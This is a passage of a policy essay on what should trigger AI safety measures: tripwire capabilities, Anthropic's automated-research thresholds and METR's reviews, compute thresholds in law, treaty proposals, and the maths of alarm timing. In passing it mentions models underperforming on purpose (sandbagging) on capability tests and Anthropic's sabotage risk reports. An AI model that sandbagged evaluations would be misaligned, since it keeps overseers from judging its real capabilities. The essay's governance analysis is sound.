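Safety rules can't rely on fixed dates the way the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft now does, so they need another trigger. AI companies have mostly tied their precautions to abilities narrower than AGI, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Lawmakers have mostly tied duties to the amount of computation used to train a model. Both kinds of trigger are easier to check than the example bar, except that the ability closest to AGI, automating AI research, has been almost as hard to judge as AGI itself.

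### If-then commitments

Many company policies consist of if-then commitments, which require a developer to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay deployment or development if the safeguards aren't ready. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, gives the example of a model that can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to ensure that consumers can't easily get such help from it. Karnofsky calls the capability that triggers the safeguards a tripwire. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

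The if-then format appeals to people who disagree about the future. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out that they don't have to agree that a danger is imminent, only that certain precautions would be necessary if it came.

Karnofsky proposes five criteria for a tripwire:

- It is connected to a plausible way of causing harm.
- The safeguards are hard to put in place. If they were cheap, developers could simply adopt them now.
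- Without safeguards, there is a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
- The description is specific enough to guide the design of a test.
- The capability might emerge relatively soon.

AGI fits these criteria badly because it is connected to too many possible harms to suggest any particular safeguard. A tripwire for biological weapons, by contrast, suggests filtering a model's answers and protecting the model against theft.

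Karnofsky also suggests pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that can practically be run. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task that is as difficult as making such a weapon. A model that passes may still lack the dangerous ability, but no practical test could show this, so the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has the ability. Developers can then design tests that are easier to run and that measure skills the limit eval requires. Failing one of these tests is evidence that a model would also fail the limit eval.

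A tripwire reverses the burden of proof in the 59-task test described earlier, where a system had to demonstrate its ability before the certifier would declare anything. The developer must instead show that the ability is absent, and it can no longer make that case once models pass the quick tests.

Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests are too easy to show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

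In May 2025, Anthropic activated the safeguards it calls ASL-3 without waiting to be certain that its model had crossed the threshold. These include software that screens users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic found the burden reasonable. A trigger can therefore work even when nobody knows whether a model has crossed the threshold, as long as the response is not too burdensome to carry out by mistake.

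### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter contains an if-then commitment about AGI itself. If a value-aligned, safety-conscious project gets close to AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to assist it. OpenAI made this commitment because it worried that late-stage AGI development could become a race with no time for adequate precautions. The typical condition, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, would be met before AGI exists, when stopping a race could still help.

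But acting early means relying on a forecast, and published forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because their definitions of it differ. These forecasts also don't cover particular projects, so applying the Charter's condition would require someone to estimate the chance that, for example, Google DeepMind succeeds within two years.

OpenAI would also have to accept that a competitor is value-aligned and safety-conscious, and the Charter doesn't name anyone else to judge this. If OpenAI's president was right in September 2026 that the company had already reached AGI, the promise can no longer apply, because no competitor can reach it first.

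*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, lists five newer principles that don't include the promise to stop competing. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before continuing its work. He doesn't state what would trigger this collaboration, and it would be a much smaller sacrifice than ceasing to compete. The post doesn't withdraw the older promise, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by it.

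### Automated AI research

Karnofsky proposes six tripwires, and the closest to AGI is the ability to automate AI research and development or dramatically speed it up. He estimated in 2024 that the top teams had no more than a few hundred researchers and engineers each. Running many copies of a model that could replace them might be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands of people. The copies could build better models, which would speed up research further. Companies might then have little time to prepare safeguards for whatever came next.

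Karnofsky also treats AI research as an early indicator for other fields. Developers have a strong reason to train models for their own work, experiments give fast feedback, and the work requires little physical presence. A system that can do AI research may therefore appear before one that can do research in robotics or weapons design.

Still, a system could meet this threshold without meeting the example bar for AGI. For instance, it might be able to run a research laboratory but not teach a class or negotiate a lease.

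The table summarises how Karnofsky and three companies have defined the threshold. The entries for OpenAI come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and those for Google DeepMind come from the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Both frameworks are the companies' equivalents of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Source | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress |
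|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2024 | Does all the tasks of a top company's main research teams at similar total cost | Dramatic acceleration compared with 2022–2024 |
| Anthropic, 2024–2025 | Does all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher | Dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling" |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Still assessed for new models | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year |
| OpenAI, "High" | Helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | None |
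| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research scientist | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Does all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | Substantially faster than historical rates |

These definitions use two methods. One compares the system with a worker, as the example bar does, and the other measures how fast the whole field or company is progressing. The required speed varies, so a company whose AI tripled its rate of progress would be well past Anthropic's threshold but short of OpenAI's "Critical" level, which requires a fivefold increase.

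### How Anthropic tried to rule out the threshold

Anthropic has the longest public record of applying such a threshold. Its October 2024 policy covered AI that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" or dramatically accelerate effective scaling, which roughly means growth in computing power after allowing for better algorithms. In March 2025, Anthropic split these into two levels. If a model crossed the entry-level researcher threshold, called AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have to identify the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how the company had reduced them.

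At first, Anthropic could use tests to rule out that a model had reached the threshold. By early 2026, models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work, so its decision about Claude Opus 4.6 depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines that survey in detail.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and the survey would have appeared to rule out the threshold unanimously. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

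Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the original question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured anyone, but following up only the high answers can bias a survey, because any employees who had misread the question and answered too low would not have been discovered.

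METR also doubts that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. In its 2025 trial with experienced software developers, participants thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The survey's framing may have added to the problem, since one heading referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months.

METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, mainly because of its own evaluations and because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Months of public use provide good evidence, but a developer doesn't have it when deciding whether to release a model.

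Even a perfect survey might have measured the wrong thing. METR points out that AI could do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still choose the research direction. Progress could then speed up enormously without any researcher being fully replaced. This is the same breadth problem as in the example bar, but within a single occupation. A system that does 95% of a researcher's tasks doesn't replace the researcher, but it may create most of the danger that the threshold is supposed to detect.

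Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that confidently ruling out the threshold was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it liked. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future model that was clearly more capable, so that it would not have to settle whether each one crossed the threshold. Its report on Opus 4.6 put the overall risk at "very low but not negligible". As with the biological safeguards, this approach worked because the response was not too burdensome. A company is less likely to pause AI development for months over a threshold it may not have crossed.

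### The 2026 rewrite and the doubling test

Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But it found capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, and it could not make a strong case to outsiders while it was uncertain itself. Some of the safeguards it had planned for more capable models also seemed impossible for one company to provide. For example, Anthropic cites a RAND report that found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and will probably need help from national security agencies.

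The new version therefore has two lists, one of safeguards that Anthropic plans to pursue whatever its competitors do and one of more ambitious safeguards that it recommends for the whole industry. What happens when a model crosses a threshold now depends heavily on which list a safeguard is on. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets instead of hard commitments, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

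The AI research threshold became a test of whether AI can compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Readers soon noticed that this could refer to either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of capability improvement.

The two readings give very different results. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated in late 2026 that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

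Some of this difference probably comes from employees overestimating the benefit. But both figures could be roughly right if only part of the work gets faster. Suppose AI speeds up half the work twelvefold and leaves the other half, such as waiting for training runs, unchanged. The whole process then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 of the original time, so it is only 1.85 times as fast.

Measuring the speed of progress avoids asking whether AI can replace a particular person, but one difficulty is deciding how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason and attributes most of the acceleration to AI. If the total increase is 0.9 times the old rate and AI caused between half and all of it, AI alone raised the rate to between 1.45 and 1.9 times its old level. Using the ends of METR's interval widens this range to between 1.25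 and 2.8, which puts a threshold of 2 in the middle.

The choice of baseline matters too. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy refers to 2018–2024, when progress may have been slower. METR's time horizons, for instance, have grown about 2.2 times as fast since 2024 as over the whole period since 2019. If other capabilities followed a similar pattern, 1.9 times the 2024–2025 rate would be far more than twice the 2018–2024 rate. But much of that earlier acceleration had other causes, such as larger training budgets, so a certifier would have to subtract that part.

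Finally, a rate takes time to measure. A company can test what a model can do today, but it needs several models and months of data to show that the rate of progress has doubled. The models responsible for the speedup are in use during those months.

### A threshold both met and not met

Anthropic's assessments changed quickly during 2026. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers and did not cross the threshold for acceleration due to AI. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. That lower bound is short of a doubling, but the actual speed-up could be higher.

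On 5 November, METR published the findings of its investigation inside the company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers are very uncertain. A companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

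*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic statements that look contradictory. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic reports that it does not consider the model to have met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, which had warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. The new text states that Anthropic has met it, based on what the company expects from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it has observed from current models.

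Zinner argues that both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. This seems right, but a rule then has to specify which one counts. By 10 November, the safeguards were already due if the trigger applies to the company's rate of progress, but not if it applies to a released model.

Anthropic also has different incentives when writing the two documents. A system card accompanies a product the company wants to sell. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus may face legal claims, so it has a reason to disclose a crossing early. These incentives don't show which statement is more accurate, but they conflict for a certifier that publishes both kinds of document.

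Anthropic's determination rests on much more evidence than the Charter's even odds within two years, since the company knows its own unreleased models, but it is still partly a forecast. Anthropic accepted less certainty in exchange for an earlier warning. Even so, if METR's suspicion about the July models is correct, Anthropic declared the threshold met nearly four months late.

Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy. The conflict between secrecy and outside checking will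 probably recur with any threshold for AI research, because the best evidence that a company has sped up its research includes how it did so.

Anthropic has made outside review somewhat stronger. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of its directors, can request an external review of a risk report, and the reviewers need the Trust's approval. For the review of the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication but didn't use it. METR wanted to limit the company's control to redactions. In the November reviews, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information.

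### Why laws count computing operations

If a law applied only to models that could automate AI research, regulators would have to settle the same disputes. Legislators have mostly relied on training compute instead, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

For a standard language model, a common approximation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and 17 trillion training tokens (the word fragments it learns from) takes about 10^25 operations to train. An inspector can check this figure from the hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations per second, or perhaps 4 × 10^14 in practice, so 10,000 of them take about 29 days to perform 10^25. A developer can do this calculation before training begins, and the result doesn't depend on harnesses, graders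 or whether the model underperforms on purpose.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this figure, or of learning that it will. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

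The figure only creates a presumption. A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such risks despite its size. The Commission can designate a smaller model that does, and it can change the figure. The law defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. This standard is very different from an AGI threshold, because some model is always the most advanced, whether or not it is close to human ability.

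California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Anthropic notes that these laws and the EU's code of practice require developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks.

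The computing threshold decides which developers the law covers, but developers set the capability thresholds in their own frameworks. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and it must follow its published framework. It can change the framework, but must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law thus makes a company's own if-then commitments partly enforceable without defining any dangerous capability thresholds itself, though there is little to enforce if the company's thresholds are vague.

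Training compute is a poor measure of ability. By most estimates, GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 operations in 2022, which exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25, yet its 50% time horizon was only 3.5 minutes. Models with horizons 200 times as long also exceed the threshold. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If the computation required falls by two-thirds every year, a model that took 10^25 operations to train in 2024 could be matched in 2026 with about 10^24, and a regulator who left the threshold unchanged would miss the newer model.

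Much of a system's ability now also depends on what happens after training. Two changes to the harness nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one set of puzzle games, without more training. A training threshold can't detect such gains. It works reasonably well for deciding which few companies should face closer inspection, which is how the EU and California use it, but it would be a very unreliable sign that AGI had arrived.

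### US measures that name AGI or superintelligence

A few US measures mention AGI or superintelligence, but they rarely make its arrival the trigger. The defence authorisation act for 2026 told the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee studies how more advanced AI, including AGI, might develop and how the department should adopt and govern it, and it must report to Congress by the end of January 2027. Because every step is tied to a date, the committee can begin work without anyone having to define AGI or agree that it is near, but the act doesn't specify what the department must do if AGI arrives.

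The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme before deploying an advanced system. The bill defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers who deployed one without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill also defines artificial superintelligence, roughly as AI that can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended settings and match or exceed people in most domains. The fines don't depend on that definition, but evaluators would look for superintelligence, among other things, and the department would use what it learned to propose permanent rules to Congress.

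This order seems sensible. Computing power determines who must submit to testing, and experts examine the vaguer concept afterwards, when a mistake does less harm than a wrongful fine. Its weakness is that nobody would have to submit a capable system trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

The White House accord of September 2026 has "Super Intelligence" in its title, but its commitments on controls and audits are voluntary. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closer to a capability trigger because it would base a prohibition on what an AI can do, so much more depends on its phrase "across most fields".

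### Two proposals that avoid a single AGI test

Researchers at MIRI avoid the problem by setting a limit far below any plausible AGI. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would be allowed only under monitoring. Anyone who owns more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in facilities that inspectors can monitor.

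At the speed assumed above, 16 chips perform about 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second, so they would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and five years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore break the monitoring rule within weeks, but would need years to break the ban unless they combined several clusters.

The limit is fixed, so it would gradually become less safe as algorithms improve. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research that could make training more efficient. Compliance with this restriction is much harder to verify than the number of chips in a building, because an algorithm may consist of a few pages of notes. The treaty would also block many harmless models, which its supporters accept because they think superintelligence could cause human extinction.

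In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, defines AGI as autonomous general intelligence and argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A chess program is highly capable but narrow, and a system can answer difficult questions on any subject without acting on its own. Aguirre would apply lighter rules to systems that lack at least one of the three properties, so developers could still build powerful tools.

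For systems that combine all three, he proposes strict liability, under which the developer pays for harm even if it wasn't careless. Much of the definition problem would then fall to a court after an accident rather than a certifier before release. The court would examine one system and one incident instead of 2,596 projects. A developer unsure how a court would classify its system would also have a reason to make it less autonomous or less general. But liability can't compensate anyone for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer.

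Aguirre therefore adds fixed limits of 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 operations per second for running a system. A system running at that maximum speed would take about four months to perform 10^27 operations.

Aguirre's three properties still need thresholds. For example, a developer could require a person to click "approve" every hour and claim that its system isn't autonomous, even if the person approves everything. The example bar has the same gap. An advantage of Aguirre's proposal is that its limits on computation remain in force even if a system's autonomy is misjudged, though the mistake would change who is liable for harm and which rules apply.

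## How early an alarm should sound, and whether AGI is the right event

Whichever trigger an alarm uses, it can go off too early or too late, and the right balance depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a system has crossed the threshold, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. Sounding the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, while staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The alarm should sound when silence costs more, which is when:

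p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the alarm should sound at any probability above 1/21, or about 5%.

A contract needs a higher probability threshold than a safety alarm. When two companies divide money, a false alarm costs one of them roughly what a miss costs the other, so the rule gives a threshold of 50%. The same evidence can therefore justify a safety alarm without justifying a contractual declaration. In the earlier sandbagging example, a system that had failed its test still had a 25% chance of meeting the bar for AGI. That is five times the probability the safety alarm requires, but too low to end a company's rights.

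Both costs depend on the response, so one threshold can have several alarm levels. The cost ratios in this table are invented.

| Response | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the system | 100 times | 1% |
| Add safeguards | 20 times | 5% |
| Pause training for six months | 3 times | 25% |
| End a contractual right | Equal | 50% |

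C_miss includes only the harm that the response would have prevented. If added safeguards are half as effective as expected, the ratio falls from 20 to 10 and the required probability rises to 9%.

In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that drastic government action against AI would be costly and ineffective. Nuclear nonproliferation has required an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though weapons are easier to control because they need enriched uranium. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and they expect rival states to match the best models within months. If they are right, C_false is higher than it looks and C_miss is lower, so governments should wait for stronger evidence before acting drastically. They would rather invest in resilience, meaning defences spread across society that help whether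 or not an alarm sounds.

### Where the probability comes from

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives a slightly less than 30% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, up from the author's previous estimate of about 15%. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a response is worthwhile at any probability above about 5%, so the change makes no difference. At 15%, a response is worthwhile if a miss is more than 5.7 times as bad, and at 30% if it is more than 2.3 times as bad. The new estimate therefore changes the decision only for people who put the ratio between 2.3 and 5.7.

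The author calls these guesses "pretty reflectively unstable". Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, told the Harvard Gazette (*Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, 2026) that anyone with a firm timetable for self-improving AI is "deluded or selling something". In a 2024 essay listed in *At a glance*, a guide to their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probability estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy.

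The rule can't correct for bad inputs. Someone who believes that a miss means human extinction can set C_miss so high that the alarm should always be on, which makes it uninformative. But waiting for near-certainty also implies a judgement about how bad each error is. Requiring a probability of 95% makes sense only if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss, which few people would say about a dangerous system.

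### What repeated false alarms do to trust

An alarm that sounds at a probability of exactly 1/21 will be false 20 times out of 21. If each false alarm causes a tenth of the people who still respond to stop responding, only 12% will respond to a real alarm that comes after 20 false ones.

C_false therefore has to include a false alarm's effect on later alarms. If this doubles C_false, the required probability rises from 5% to 9%. Keeping the response to the most sensitive alarm small also helps. A few inspectors can investigate 20 false alarms as part of their job, but a government that halted an industry for 20 false alarms would probably not be able to halt it again.

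### Counting back from the response

An alarm also has to leave enough time to act. Suppose a government needs 18 months to pass a law, hire inspectors and secure data centres. If time horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, the alarm should sound at this horizon:

alarm horizon = threshold horizon × 2^(−response time / doubling time)

If horizons double every four months, they double 4.5 times in 18 months, so an alarm for 167-hour tasks has to sound when horizons reach about 7 hours. The table gives the results for other response times and for METR's two doubling times.

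| Response time | 89-day doubling | 4-month doubling | 196-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 40 hours | 59 hours | 88 hours |
| 18 months | 2 hours | 7 hours | 24 hours |
| 36 months | 2 minutes | 20 minutes | 3.5 hours |

All of these horizons use the threshold's success rate, which is 95% for the example bar. METR's best-known figures are at 50%, so Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours doesn't mean a 7-hour alarm is overdue. The model's 80% horizon was about three hours, which implies a 95% horizon between 13 and 43 minutes, depending on the curve used to extrapolate.

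If software horizons start at 43 minutes in May 2026 and double every four months, the 7-hour alarm would sound in about mid-2027. With the 89-day doubling time, the 2-hour alarm would sound in about October 2026. With the lower starting point and the 196-day doubling time, the 24-hour alarm would not sound until about the beginning of 2030. When a miss would do much more harm than a false alarm, it makes sense to plan for the fast trend even if it is not the most likely one.

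A constant doubling time is a poor assumption if the worry is that AI will speed up its own development. If the doubling time fell from four months to two halfway through an 18-month response, the alarm would have to sound at about 1.5 hours instead of 7.

### The price of an early bar

An early bar is much easier to test. With 7-hour tasks, the human baseline for the 2,596-task test would take about 19,000 hours instead of 430,000, and a certifier could have results within weeks. GDPval already uses tasks of about that length, although it compares models with people instead of measuring a success rate.

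But passing an early test is weaker evidence that the feared event is coming. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* points out that GPT-5.2 reached parity with professionals on GDPval while AI's economic effects remained muted. Parity is a lower standard than 95% success, but a government using it as an early alarm for mass unemployment would have had little to respond to.

Long tasks may also require abilities that short ones don't. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd describes current systems as expert at coding tasks that take several hours. But he thinks nearly everyone is better than these systems at running a project that lasts more than about two days, such as getting a bathroom redecorated. If so, progress could stall somewhere between 7 and 167 hours.

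How early an alarm sounds also depends on the kind of task it is based on. A Redwood Research author expects AI to have a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that can be checked easily and with few resources. If such tasks counted toward the threshold, the alarm could go off long before a system could do a day of a lawyer's work.

### The case against any AGI alarm

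In *AGI is not a milestone*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue against the assumption behind an AGI alarm, that AGI is an event worth detecting. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapon, which was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because an explosion leaves no doubt that the weapon works and its use had immediate effects. They expect AGI's arrival to be open to doubt and to have no immediate effects. When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement.

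Kapoor and Narayanan's main argument is about diffusion, the process by which people and organisations adopt a technology. Before a new ability affects the economy, companies have to build products around it, reorganise their work and train their staff, and governments have to settle the rules. This took decades for electricity and computing. Workers also adapt by moving to tasks that machines don't yet do. This is part of what Kapoor and Narayanan mean by calling AI a normal technology. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* explains that the term doesn't imply a small impact, since it also covers electricity and the internet.

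They also argue that people can recognise AGI only in retrospect, because each way of defining it fails beforehand:

- Some definitions refer to effects on the world, such as outperforming people at most valuable work. Whether an AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on patients, and no laboratory test can settle that.
- Others refer to what happens inside the system, such as whether it truly understands the world, which is hard to observe.
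- Others use benchmarks, and developers can optimise for those without making the system useful.

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish capability, which is a property of an AI system, from power, which people give the system by deciding what it may do. They think people can keep withholding power from AI systems no matter how capable they become, so no level of capability marks the point where control becomes impossible.

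These are good reasons not to treat an AGI declaration as a forecast of unemployment. A system could meet the example bar in a test and still lack the licences, access and customers it would need to replace anyone. But the same reasons give less support for ignoring a capability that could cause harm without wide adoption.

### Where diffusion matters less

One such case is AI development itself. In *Self-sufficient AI*, a post on her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) proposes an alternative to AGI as a milestone. She doubts, in a footnote, that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks will delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist. The industry is lightly regulated, its staff like new technology, and its companies are already automating as much of their own research as they can.

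In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argued that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks in real organisations, which limits how fast they can spread. Cotra asked whether they might instead apply what they learn in fields where data are easy to collect to other work. If so, one lab's progress could reach many occupations quickly, but otherwise even a very capable system would have to learn each trade slowly.

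Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can misuse AI to cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their optimism about misuse depends instead on defenders benefiting from AI as much as attackers do.

They also accept that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. So they support early warning systems for it, but point out that definitions of AGI don't capture it. A system could qualify as AGI while being far from improving itself, or the reverse.

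In a September 2026 note, Narayanan goes further and expects no sudden change even if AI can do every task that people can specify. People will still do the work between tasks that is hard to formalise, which keeps them in control. A closed loop without this human work could end that control, and he considers it arguably a more important and tractable target for regulation than computing thresholds or superintelligence. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), a post by an OpenAI employee who thinks much of the worry about self-improvement is overblown, also supports laws to keep humans in practical control of AI development.

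People who disagree about AGI may thus be able to agree on an alarm for AI that develops its successors without people, even if they still disagree about what would happen next. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the feedback from AI to AI progress would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing so too. His estimate is a reason to begin with responses that impose little burden, but there is still reason to measure how strong the feedback is.

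### Blurred edges

Vague definitions of AGI don't settle whether it matters, because a concept can have an unclear boundary and still refer to something real. No particular minute separates day from night, but everyone can tell noon from midnight, and a traffic law can still work when it sets a somewhat arbitrary time for drivers to switch on their headlights.

This answers the claim that AGI can't matter because nobody can define it exactly, but it does not help a certifier who has to judge a borderline system. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud of related ideas. When AI was far from the cloud, people could use the term and understand one another. She thinks the best systems are now inside it, having passed some definitions of AGI while falling well short of others, so a listener can no longer tell which definition a speaker means. This happened because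 AI's abilities are so uneven. If they had all improved together, systems might have met the various definitions at about the same time.

Toner advises anyone who expects a sudden change to say what would cause it. Fully automated AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, for example, while AI as adaptable as people could cause massive, permanent job losses. The two scenarios need different alarms because they call for different responses.

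### Separate milestones

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three milestones by what would happen to a sector's output if all the people, or all the machines, disappeared:

- Adequacy is the first point at which machines could make any progress without people. Farming has many machines but has never reached this point, because they would all stand idle without farmers.
- Parity is the first point at which losing the AI systems would slow progress more than losing the people.
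- Supremacy is the first point at which removing the people would increase output.

Suppose an AI company would lose 60% of its progress without its AI systems and 70% without its staff. The company would be past adequacy but not yet at parity. The two losses add up to more than 100% because the staff and the AI systems depend on each other.

Cotra applies the milestones to two sectors: AI research, and AI production, which includes chip factories and power plants. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that and supremacy within another year. If she is right, an alarm at adequacy would give about two years' notice of parity, enough for the 18-month response.

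Adequacy may pass unnoticed, because nobody would hand research over to AI systems that could barely do it. Cotra would not be totally shocked to learn that AI systems had already reached it. A company could test for it by giving AI agents a small share of its computing power for several months and forbidding staff to help. Cotra guesses that current agents would get catastrophically stuck within weeks.

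Her other milestone, self-sufficient AI, is a population of AI systems that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. It would need robots to maintain power stations, mine quartz and build chips. Cotra thinks this could happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never happen (Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*). The milestone is useful for forecasting because it exposes such disagreements, but it would make a very late alarm. Cotra warns against waiting for it before adopting safeguards.

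### Capabilities, levels and economic data

Participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting wanted governments to watch for particular capabilities, because the risks don't depend on a single milestone. The policy options in the January 2026 report include thresholds for automating research and for contributing meaningfully to military decisions, each paired with signs officials can observe. Some of these signs are outside AI. For instance, participants suggested monitoring for increased bioweapons activity as AI improves.

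This approach can give an earlier warning than the example bar, since a system may help an amateur build a weapon years before it can do 90% of non-physical occupations. As with the companies' tripwires, each capability suggests its own safeguard. But each capability also needs its own test, and the list may leave out a danger that later arises.

Graded levels, like those of Morris and colleagues, would let the response grow with the evidence, but only if the levels are close enough together. Todd reports that even the 2025 update of their paper rates current systems as "Emerging" and not yet "Competent". METR's 50% horizons grew about sixtyfold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, but the level did not change, so an alarm tied to the next level would not have sounded.

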